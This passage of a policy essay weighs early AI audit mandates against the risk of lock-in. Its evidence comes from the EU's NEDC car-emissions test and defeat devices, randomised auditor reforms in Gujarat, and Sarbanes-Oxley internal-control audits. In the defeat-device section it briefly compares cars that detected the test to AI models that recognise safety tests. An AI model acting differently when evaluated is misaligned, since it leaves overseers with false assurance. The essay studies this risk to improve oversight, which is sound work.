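Lock-in is a greater danger if agencies have become too slow to revise their rules. Many American legal scholars believe they have, and call the problem ossification. The best-known statement of this view, McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), argued that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had so burdened federal rulemaking that agencies were looking for ways around it.

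McGarity put much of the blame on the courts. In the 1970s, judges began to take a "hard look" at new rules, which meant asking agencies for detailed reasons and evidence that they had considered alternatives. Presidents added more reviews, including cost-benefit analyses of major rules. Agencies then spent years building a record that could survive a lawsuit. Another law professor, Richard Pierce, argued that an agency would seldom begin a rule if it expected five to ten years of work and only an even chance of winning in court.

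Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the federal agency that regulates car safety lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about recalls. The agency largely stopped setting requirements in advance and turned to recalling defective cars. An AI regulator in that position might leave an old audit method in force and deal with dangerous models one at a time.

For two decades hardly anyone checked whether such cases were typical. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) did so using the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and completed through the normal public procedure from 1950 to 1990, which came to 2,792 separate proposals and 2,718 final rules. If rulemaking had ossified in the mid-1970s, the department should have produced fewer rules afterwards, taken longer over each and abandoned more proposals.

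Instead, the department proposed and completed over 50% more rules a year from 1976 onwards than in the preceding two decades. Of the nine agencies within it that existed in both periods, only three produced fewer, and changes in their responsibilities may explain much of the decline. The Bureau of Mines, for example, nearly stopped writing rules after Congress and the department moved its safety work elsewhere. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the department could still produce large numbers of rules relatively quickly, and that the evidence for widespread ossification is weak. Their earlier study of agencies across the federal government, which ran up to 2006, reached a similar result. Pierce disagreed in a reply, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*.

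These findings are good evidence that federal agencies can still make rules, but weaker evidence of how long they take to revise them. An agency can issue a hundred new rules a year while leaving an outdated test in place. Much of the growth at the Interior Department came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to decide which species to protect under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Adding a species to a list is a different task from replacing a technical test that companies have spent money learning to pass. The researchers accept that some rules are extremely delayed, and mention the long, unsuccessful effort to set federal standards for workplace ergonomics. To judge the risk for AI audits, we would want to know how long agencies take to replace test methods after experts have found them inadequate.

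### When acting early is worth the risk

Even a method that lasts too long may be better than years without any audit. A simple calculation can show how much delay would be too much. It needs four quantities:

- *h* is the net benefit of the crude audit in each year, after subtracting its costs and any harm from false assurance.
- *T* is the number of years that lawmakers would otherwise wait for a better method.
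- *L* is the yearly shortfall of the crude audit compared with the better one.
- *d* is the number of extra years for which the early mandate delays the better method.

If lawmakers wait, the public gets no benefit for *T* years and then gets *h* + *L* a year from the better audit. If they act now, the public gets *h* a year from the start but waits longer for the better audit.

| Period | Yearly benefit if lawmakers act now | Yearly benefit if they wait |
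|---|---|---|
| First *T* years | *h* | 0 |
| Next *d* years | *h* | *h* + *L* |
| Afterwards | *h* + *L* | *h* + *L* |

Acting now gains *hT* in the first period and loses *Ld* in the second. It is therefore the better choice if

*hT* > *Ld*.

Suppose the crude audit is worth 2 a year, the better audit would be worth 3 a year, and lawmakers would otherwise wait three years for the better one. Acting now gains 6 over those three years, then loses 1 for every year that the crude audit delays the better one. The loss cancels the gain after six years of delay, when the crude audit has been in force for nine years. With these figures, a method that lasted as long as the European car test would leave the public worse off than if lawmakers had waited. A method that lasted only three years would cause no delay and keep the full gain of 6.

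If false assurance makes *h* negative, acting now is worse than waiting, even if the mandate doesn't delay the better method. A crude audit worth −1 a year would do 3 units of damage over the three years lawmakers could have waited, and any delay would add to the loss.

The formula treats the shortfall, *L*, as constant, but it may grow as AI changes and the audit stays the same. If *L* grew from 1 in the first year of delay to 2 in the second and 3 in the third, the early gain of 6 would be gone after three years instead of six. The formula also omits the cost of switching. If replacing the first method costs 2 more than introducing the better one from scratch, and *L* stays at 1, the break-even delay falls from six years to four.

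Other omissions favour acting early. The formula assumes that the better method will be ready after *T* years even if nobody pays for audits in the meantime. If a mandate speeds up research, *d* becomes negative, and an early law might be worth passing even if its first audits do some harm. People who value earlier benefits more than later ones also have a reason to prefer the early audit. Steady yearly averages also fit poorly with rare catastrophes, since one missed disaster could outweigh decades of small benefits.

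Nobody has reliable values for these quantities for frontier AI. But the lock-in argument concerns *d* and *L*, while the ritual argument concerns *h*, so a critic who can show that the first audits would be worse than nothing does not need to prove lock-in. Showing that better methods are coming establishes only that *L* is positive. The case for waiting would still depend on how long the law would delay those methods and on what the crude audits would achieve in the meantime.

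## The European laboratory test for car emissions

For about twenty years, the European Union used the same laboratory test to judge new cars. The test was part of type approval, in which an authority certifies a new model before anyone may sell it. It examined a product, whereas the Illinois audit examines how a company manages risk. But in both cases the law requires the check, the company pays the outside examiners, and a favourable result may reassure people who cannot verify it. The car test is unusually good evidence because researchers could compare its results with the fuel that cars burned on the road.

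### A fixed drive on rollers

European regulators developed the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) in the 1970s and last amended it in the late 1990s. *From Laboratory to Road International* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which a technician put the car on rollers, which act like a treadmill, and followed a set timetable of speeds for about twenty minutes. The timetable began with four identical stretches of slow urban driving and ended with a faster one that reached 120 km/h. The laboratory had to be between 20°C and 30°C, and the car's air conditioning stayed off. Instruments measured carbon dioxide (CO2), which depends almost entirely on how much fuel the car burns, and pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

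The CO2 result became much more important in 2009, when the EU set its first binding targets. Each manufacturer's new cars had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometre (g/km) by 2015. Until 2019, the penalty for each car sold was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for every gram after that. A manufacturer that missed by 10 g/km would owe €710 a car. Because the penalty was based on laboratory results, cutting emissions only in the test reduced it as much as cutting them on the road too.

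### The gap between laboratory and road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap between official and on-road emissions since 2012. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the official figure, so a car rated at 100 g/km that emits 142 g/km on the road has a gap of 42%. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017) combined records of about 1.1 million cars in eight countries, drawn from company fuel cards, leasing firms, magazine road tests and websites where drivers log their fuel. The average gap rose from about 9% for cars from 2001 to 42% for those from 2016.

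People who log their fuel may not be typical drivers, but the gap grew in all 14 sources. In the ICCT's next update, *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) also found that data from the largest website closely matched a German household survey designed to be representative.

The gap grew faster after the 2009 targets, as Goodhart's law would predict, although the test had not changed. The 2019 update estimated that a new car's owner also paid about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figure implied, and that eleven governments that taxed cars by their official emissions lost about €10 billion in 2016.

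### How manufacturers lowered the figure

Much of the gap came from practices the rules allowed. Before the laboratory test, the manufacturer measured how strongly air and friction slowed the car. A driver accelerated on a track, put the car in neutral and let it coast. A technician later set the laboratory rollers to match the measured resistance. Manufacturers could bake or shave the tyres, open the brake calipers and choose a smooth, hard track. The car then coasted further, so the rollers resisted it less and it burned less fuel in the laboratory. Nobody independent verified the resistance values, and the public could not see them.

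The resistance values account for more than a third of the gap by one estimate, and tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory account for more than half by another. Manufacturers could, for example, submit a specially prepared "golden vehicle". Equipment that the test left switched off, such as air conditioning, explained a smaller share.

Manufacturers also tuned cars to the test. Tietge, Mock and colleagues (2017) found in *From laboratory to road* that, across the German market, the gap between laboratory and road results increased with new model generations. If drivers' habits had been the main cause, the gap should have grown more evenly instead of jumping when a manufacturer redesigned a car.

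This is means-ends decoupling, since manufacturers did carry out the required test. The gap shows how far the test results had diverged from actual emissions, which few audit regimes make it possible to measure.

Some manufacturers went further and used software that reduced pollution controls outside test conditions. EU law banned these "defeat devices", with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen installed them in 11 million diesel vehicles, according to the trade article *Report Cites Lax Oversight, Delays in European Emission Rules*. The scandal broke in September 2015 and concerned nitrogen oxides, so it does not explain the CO2 gap.

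*Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), the report of a European Parliament inquiry, describes how software could exploit the test's predictability. Some cars ran their pollution controls fully only near the laboratory's prescribed temperatures. Others reduced them after about as long as the test lasted. Repeating the NEDC would only have recreated the conditions in which the controls worked. AI models that can recognise a safety test raise a similar problem.

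The inquiry found that no European authority had looked for defeat devices before the scandal, and that all had used only the NEDC when approving cars. Yet American regulators had found such devices in the 1990s. Researchers had also known for years that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but most blamed the outdated test and legal tuning. Because the test was known to be weak, people had an innocent explanation for results they should have investigated.

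### Why the test lasted so long

A 2007 regulation required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to keep the test under review and adapt it if it no longer reflected emissions on the road. The Commission could do this through a committee of national officials, without a new Act. Officials had known about the discrepancy in nitrogen oxides since at least 2004 or 2005. A new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), became compulsory for new models only in September 2017, a revision lag of about twelve years.

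A road test for nitrogen oxides arrived at the same time, and its history is better documented. The Commission's researchers began road tests with portable instruments in 2007, and in November 2010 they reported that the method was robust enough for regulation. Officials then expected to have a procedure ready by the end of 2012. A working group started in January 2011 but did not choose portable instruments until February 2013. National officials approved the procedure in May 2015 and its emission limits that October, a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke.

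Several witnesses told the inquiry that a repeatable road test was hard to develop, and that the first portable instruments for cars were inaccurate. This helps explain the delay before 2010, but it explains the later delay less well, because the Commission's researchers had already judged the method usable. Gieseke and Gerbrandy blamed the delay on industry pressure, governments that wanted to spare carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis, and a Commission that lacked the will to act. Experts from the car industry made up more than half of the working group and repeatedly reopened questions it had settled.

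The new road test also had a weaker limit. The law allowed diesel cars 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but officials initially let them emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. The multiplier was due to fall to 1.5 for new models in 2020. Part of it allowed for measurement error, but the inquiry found that officials had raised it further without a technical justification, to satisfy manufacturers and national governments.

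This case is strong evidence for the lock-in argument, and it complicates the usual remedy. The Commission had a legal duty to revise the test, a procedure for doing so and, eventually, a working alternative. But it had no deadline, and many of the people helping to design the replacement worked for companies that had adapted to the old test.

Other countries did better with imperfect tests. Japan replaced its old driving cycle between 2008 and 2011. The United States judged manufacturers by a limited pair of laboratory cycles, and official figures there were also well below emissions on the road, but Tietge and colleagues found that this gap grew more slowly than Europe's. American regulators retested cars both from the production line and already in use, and they could fine manufacturers for misstated figures. They also adjusted official figures towards road values when estimating the effect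 of a new rule. In Europe, by contrast, testing firms competed for manufacturers' business, and no central authority could order recalls or impose fines. The four-country comparison cannot isolate the effect of enforcement, since the cars and data also differed, but the gap also grew quickly in China, which used the NEDC as Europe did.

### Was the old test worse than none?

The EU's experience doesn't show that lawmakers should have waited for a better test before setting targets. Before 2009, Europe had relied for about ten years on voluntary commitments, with little progress. The ICCT's 2019 update allows a rough comparison of the two periods:

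| Cars first sold in | Official average, g/km | Estimated road average, g/km |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 |

Estimated road emissions fell by 4 g/km in the seven years to 2008 and by 15 g/km in the nine years after that. Fuel prices and the recession, rather than the targets, may explain some of the improvement. Still, a badly flawed test seems to have done some good, as an early mandate must to pass the break-even condition. But from 2001 to 2017 the road average fell by only 10%, while the official average fell by 30%.

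### The new test drifted too

The WLTP uses a more dynamic driving cycle, more realistic vehicle weights and temperatures, and stricter rules for measuring resistance. Before it took effect, the ICCT (2016) predicted that it would roughly halve the gap, but also found new loopholes that could widen the gap again.

Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, measured the gap between real-world and official CO2 values using records from Spritmonitor.de, a website where German drivers log their fuel. For cars built in 2018, the gap was 32.7% against the old test and 7.7% against the new one. By 2022, the gap against the new test had reached 14.1%.

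Since 2021, new combustion and plug-in hybrid cars in the EU must also carry a meter that records fuel use and distance travelled. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed readings from about 8 million cars.

| Cars | Official test | Source of road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, combustion and hybrid | NEDC | Many sources, eight countries | 9% |
| 2016, combustion and hybrid | NEDC | Many sources, eight countries | 42% |
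| 2018, combustion and hybrid | WLTP | German website | 8% |
| 2022, combustion and hybrid | WLTP | German website | 14% |
| 2023, combustion and hybrid | WLTP | On-board meters, EU | 19% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrid | WLTP | On-board meters, EU | 401% |

These figures do not form a single trend because the test changed. Official values are about 21% higher under the WLTP than under the NEDC, so changing the test shrinks the gap even if on-road emissions stay the same. For example, a car that emits 140 g/km in everyday use and is rated at 100 g/km under the NEDC has a gap of 40%. Under the WLTP, it would be rated at about 121 g/km, and the gap would be about 16%.

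The two sources also cover different drivers. Spritmonitor.de covers mostly private cars, but companies register about 60% of new cars in Europe, and company cars tend to have larger gaps. This probably helps explain why the meters show a gap 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the website does for the same years. Before the meters showed this larger gap, ACEA, the carmakers' association, had objected that the website's data were "not fully representative" and that the meters were the only official source, as Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reported.

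ACEA had a better case about the trend. Díaz and colleagues reanalysed the German data and put the gap at 11–12% for 2021 to 2023, below the earlier estimate of 14.1% for 2022. They had changed several methods, including the factors that convert litres of fuel into grams of CO2. The gap also seemed to level off in 2024. The gap measured by the meters rose from 18% to 19% between 2021 and 2023, but the meters cover only 13% of the combustion and hybrid cars registered in 2023. For these cars, the gap has grown more slowly under the new test than it did under the old one.

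The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids. It rose from 265% to 401% in two years, so the average 2023 model emitted five times its official figure. The main cause is the official formula's assumption about how much people drive on battery power. Take a car that emits 150 g/km on petrol and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes that the battery powers 80% of the distance, the official figure is 30 g/km. If the owner seldom charges the car and the battery powers only 20%, the car emits 120 g/km.

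### A target written on official values

The drift matters because regulators use the official figures to judge whether manufacturers meet their targets. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by 15%. Most of the improvement on the road came from battery-electric cars. Excluding those cars, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by only 1%. A regulator who looked only at compliance would have concluded that cars with combustion engines were becoming much cleaner.

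This comparison probably understates the fall in road emissions somewhat. The researchers estimated road emissions from the German website for most cars registered up to 2020 and from the meters after that. The meters give higher values, so switching to them makes later cars look worse. If the earlier estimates were about 5% too low, road emissions fell by about 19%, or about 6% excluding electric cars. Both figures are still far below the official reductions.

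### Correcting the figures from the road

The meters let regulators measure the outcome independently of the laboratory test. Regulators can detect drift in the official figures without waiting for a scandal, and they can correct the figures without designing another test. EU law calls for the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could adjust manufacturers' results this way from 2030.

Dornoff and colleagues illustrate their proposed method with a manufacturer whose petrol cars have an official average of 80 g/km in 2027. The gap between the manufacturer's road and official emissions was 12% when the meters were introduced and has since averaged 18%, so the cars emit about 94.4 g/km on the road. The regulator adds 3.8 g/km to make up for excess emissions from earlier cars, then divides the total of 98.2 g/km by 1.12 to return to the official scale. The cars therefore count as 87.7 g/km.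 Under this rule, a manufacturer that improved only its laboratory results would gain no lasting benefit.

The readings aren't fully independent of the industry, because manufacturers collect them over the air or at dealerships. National inspectors have also gathered them since 2023, but the EU had published none of the inspectors' data by June 2026. Comparing random samples from the two sets would be a check on the manufacturers' data. Regulators also need something they can measure, and AI catastrophes are rare, whereas every car burns fuel in ordinary use.

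Even good data do not guarantee that regulators will correct a test. The EU made its formula for plug-in hybrids more realistic in 2025 and planned another change for 2027. In June 2026, *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (newmobility.news, 2026) reported that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

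## Environmental audits in Gujarat

Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a sound way to measure industrial pollution, but many of them seem not to have used it. This differs from the European car test, which gave misleading results even when technicians followed the rules. A randomised experiment in Gujarat tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

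### A scheme written by a court

In 1995, farmers took Gujarat's government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering audits of polluting plants in addition to the state's own inspections, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The audit scheme began in 1996 and was the first of its kind in India.

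Each plant hired and paid an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report in a fixed format to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that were strict on paper. An audit team needed four members with relevant science or engineering degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. It could also close a plant that filed no report and cut off its water and electricity.

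Illinois legislators responded to the complaint about next-door neighbours working as auditors by setting rules on who may conduct audits. Gujarat had such rules from the start, but they did not make its audits reliable.

### Audits for less than the cost of the readings

Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. Many auditors also charged too little to take all the required samples and pay a laboratory to analyse them. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

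A companion report by the same researchers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or given up audit work. They told the researchers that they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them. According to TaxGuru, an Indian news site on tax and law, the court refused and told the regulator not to let the data "collect dust in the archives". In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants filed no report, although some of them disputed that the rules applied to them.

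### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, they placed 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
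- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

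Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit.

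| Rules | Auditors' readings in the band just below the limit | Back-check readings in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks were widely spread, but they would have clustered there too if plants had simply been saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply. More of the back-checks than of the auditors' readings were also very low, so some auditors had apparently reported clean plants as dirtier than they were. That wouldn't help a client, but it makes sense if auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

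Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings across all pollutants as within the limits, while the back-checks found that 56% were. From this difference, the researchers estimated that 29% of reports falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such reports by about 80%.

Plants under the new rules had the same advance notice of audits as other plants, but their auditors' readings came much closer to those from unannounced back-checks. Advance notice alone therefore probably doesn't explain the false readings at the other plants, although some could have run their filters properly on the day of the audit and turned them off before the back-check.

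In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and those 15 reported more violations under the new rules than under the old ones. Better auditors moving to the new scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement either.

### Cleaner plants

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, compared with plants under the old ones. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average, and the researchers used it to combine pollutants measured in different units. For example, one measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203 and a legal limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit. A plant that started at the average would still be at almost five times the limit.

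This estimate is much less certain than the finding about false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.40, and it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

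The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

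### Bad incentives with a good method

Auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, whichever rules a plant was under, so an immature method cannot explain the false reports. A plausible explanation is the auditors' incentives. An auditor who wanted to be rehired had reason to report favorable results, and a plant that wanted only a passing report had no reason to pay for laboratory work.

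The ritual argument starts from the premise that auditors lack a test that tracks the danger. Gujarat's auditors had such a test, and their audits still became a ritual. If lawmakers waited for reliable AI tests but then let developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did, AI audits could become a ritual too.

Better incentives would not make up for a poor test. Gujarat had policy-practice decoupling, because the rules required readings that auditors apparently did not take. Honest auditors fix that problem but not means-ends decoupling, where the test itself misses the danger. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe directly, the way the engineering colleges measured what came out of a pipe.

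The old audits probably gave little false assurance, since the regulator did not believe them. We cannot tell whether they were worse than no audits, because the experiment had no group of plants exempt from audits. The experiment does suggest that a state can greatly improve a bad audit scheme without abolishing it.

We also can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers tested them as one package, but there are some clues. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately soon after a back-check at one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, because auditors could have taken the money and still invented readings. They also expect back-checks to help less if plants can still hire a lenient auditor.

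The back-checks were cheap, at about $180 per plant per year. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people checking them. Random assignment could also be harder in fields where auditors need a long time to understand a client. The researchers suggest assignments of more than one year in those fields.

### More inspections, without much effect

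At the same time, the researchers ran a second randomised trial that increased government inspections at about half of 961 plants. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Official notices of violations rose from 0.15 to 0.35 per plant over the experiment, and the regulator threatened more closures. But the most expensive penalties, such as cutting off electricity, hardly increased.

In preliminary results, pollution was 0.10 standard deviations lower at the plants with extra inspections, a difference that could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think the threat of a penalty was too remote to change much. The regulator may also have already known about most of the worst polluters and so learned little from extra visits. The estimates from the two trials are too imprecise to show that better audits worked and extra inspections did not. Still, the inspection results do not support the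 idea that more frequent checking is enough by itself.

A later experiment in Surat supports the same conclusion. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the audit experiment, describes 344 factories with instruments that continuously reported their dust and soot emissions. Half, chosen at random, entered a market in which they had to hold tradable permits for what they emitted, while the rest remained under ordinary regulation. The factories in the market emitted 20–30% less. Because both groups had the same kind of instruments, the difference came from putting a price on the measured emissions.

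Automatic instruments need checking too. *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*, a report by India's government auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that the regulator had no system for checking whether the monitors at 355 plants worked properly.

### What the state adopted

The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but they did not take effect until early 2015 because the High Court had imposed the scheme and the regulator needed its permission to change it. Everyone involved had considered the audits unreliable by 2009, so the revision took about six years, half of it spent waiting for the court. The arrangement for hiring and paying auditors proved harder to replace than the way they measured pollution.

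Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also included the third reform, a requirement that someone double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found that on-site back-checks had still not begun in 2019, and that officials were reviewing the reports themselves. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". Gujarat therefore adopted a combination that the experiment had not tested, so we cannot assume that false reports fell by 80% across the state.

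Later evidence is discouraging but limited. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) examined audit reports from 2017 to 2019 for 26 plants, including power stations and refineries. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report, notes that only six audits calculated the total amount of air pollution a plant released, and that five of those calculations were wrong. Some figures did not match those from the regulator's inspections or continuous monitors. The regulator had not asked auditors about the missing data, and the public could not see the reports. The chapter concludes that "the very purpose" of the scheme "is defeated".

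The state government replied that the law limits the concentration of pollutants, not the total quantity, so some of the missing figures were irrelevant to compliance. The mismatches are more worrying, but they do not show which source was wrong. We also cannot determine from a review of 26 reports how often auditors still invent readings.

Other states were slow to adopt similar schemes. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on them but kept their existing rules, under which plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025, national rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) required random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company itself) among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

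In March 2026, the government chose the National Productivity Council, a public body, to run the system. In late May, the council was telling prospective auditors on its website that application forms would be available soon.

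## Internal-control audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American public companies to have an auditor examine how they control their own work. This makes the audit more like the Illinois one than the car test or the Gujarat audits, which measured pollution. Congress passed the Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Auditors had no detailed method for examining these controls at the time.

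### The controls behind the accounts

Outside auditors had checked companies' accounts since the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added a check on internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that produce those accounts. For example, a company might forbid the employee who enters an invoice from also approving its payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether these controls work, and Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to report on them.

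A company can fail an internal-control audit even if its accounts are correct. If one clerk can enter and pay invoices alone, the control is weak, however honest the clerk is. An auditor of an AI developer might similarly ask whether the manager who wants to launch a model can also approve its safety tests.

Accountants, however, have an advantage that AI auditors will seldom have. They check the accounts as well as the controls, and a large error in the accounts is a clear sign that some control failed.

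### A method that was half ready

Some of the methods for auditing internal controls existed when the Act passed in 2002. COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, had published a framework for judging controls in 1992, and a 1991 law had required large banks to have outside auditors report on theirs. But most companies had never had such an audit. William McDonough, who chaired the new audit regulator, the PCAOB, said in a press release that auditors had "merely considered" controls in the past and would now have to test them in detail (PCAOB, 2004).

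The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect audit firms and set their standards. Congress let the board decide how to audit internal controls, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB announced Auditing Standard No. 2 in March 2004, in *Board Approves Standard for Audits of Internal Control*. The standard applied to larger companies with fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004, more than two years after Congress had passed the Act.

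### Complaints about the first standard

Auditing Standard No. 2 described in detail the work auditors had to do. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Approves Standard For Internal Control Audits* (2004) reported that PCAOB officials conceded audit fees would rise.

First-year compliance cost much more than companies had expected. In 2003, the SEC estimated that management's part of the work would cost an average of $91,000 per company, excluding the auditor's fees. In early 2005, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million, including audit fees. The two figures cover different companies and different work, but those differences don't explain the whole gap.

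Companies complained that auditors worked through long lists of controls without asking which ones mattered. The standard encouraged this by requiring auditors to trace every major type of transaction through the company's systems each year and to rely mainly on their own tests. Auditors also knew that PCAOB inspectors would read their files, so testing too much was safer for them than testing too little, and the client paid for the extra work.

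Palmrose (2010), an accounting professor who had worked at the SEC, recalled that section 404 had become the "poster child" for costly new regulation. Owners and managers of small companies were especially unhappy. One person who answered an SEC advisory committee's questions predicted that the expense would discourage new companies from going public (SEC, *Responses to ACSPC Request for Public Input*, 2005).

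### The rewrite

The PCAOB proposed a replacement in December 2006 and adopted it, as Auditing Standard No. 5, the following May. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Approves New Audit Standard No. 5* described two aims: to find weak controls before they led to serious errors in the accounts, and to stop auditors from doing unnecessary work. The main changes were:

| Question | Standard No. 2 (2004) | Standard No. 5 (2007) |
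|---|---|---|
| Where does the auditor concentrate? | On controls across all significant accounts and processes | On the accounts most likely to contain a serious error |
| Whose tests count? | Mainly the auditor's own | The auditor's, with more use of tests by the company's staff and others |
| Do earlier audits count? | No, each year's evidence must stand alone | Yes, auditors may test less where past results suggest low risk |
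| Must the auditor trace every major type of transaction? | Yes | No, though tracing is often the best method |
| What does the auditor give an opinion on? | The controls and managers' assessment of them | The controls only |

Accountants call the new approach top-down and risk-based. The auditor starts with the accounts as a whole, asks where a serious error could arise, and chooses which controls to test. At a software company that sells three-year contracts, the main risk might be that managers record the revenue too early. The auditor would closely test the controls on who decides when to record it, and spend little time on those for approving taxi receipts.

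CCBJ's *The New Order Of SOX Compliance* drew attention to a change in whose tests an auditor could rely on. Auditing Standard No. 2 had required the auditor's own work to provide the "principal evidence" for the opinion. Once that rule was removed, an auditor could use a sound test by the company's internal audit department instead of repeating it.

Among companies that had the outside audit, the average yearly cost of complying with section 404 fell from about $2.9 million before the changes to $2.3 million after them, according to a company survey in a 2009 SEC staff study. Practice probably accounts for some of the saving, because a company has to document its controls from scratch only once. Small companies benefited less, and Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that they still paid proportionately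 more under the new standard.

### Why the first method did not freeze

Auditors had to use the new standard for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2007, three years after the old one took effect. The board could act this quickly because Congress had not written the method into the statute. Companies and audit firms had spent heavily on the old standard, but a single regulator could move them all to the new one on the same date.

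The power to revise a method doesn't fully explain the speed of this change. The European Commission had a similar power over the car test, but it took about twelve years to replace a test it knew was flawed. One likely reason for the difference is that American companies were paying for an excessive audit and lobbied to change it, while carmakers benefited from a lenient test and had little reason to hurry its replacement.

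AI developers would probably complain just as much about an expensive audit full of pointless checks. They would have much less reason to object to a cheap audit that missed the danger, and the public might not notice the failure. The PCAOB's quick revision is therefore good evidence that a regulator can relax a burdensome method, but weaker evidence that it would tighten one that is too easy.

Nearly two decades after Auditing Standard No. 5 was adopted, auditors still use it, with amendments and under a new number. This would be lock-in only if a better method were available and the cost of switching prevented its adoption.

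### Small companies wait, then leave

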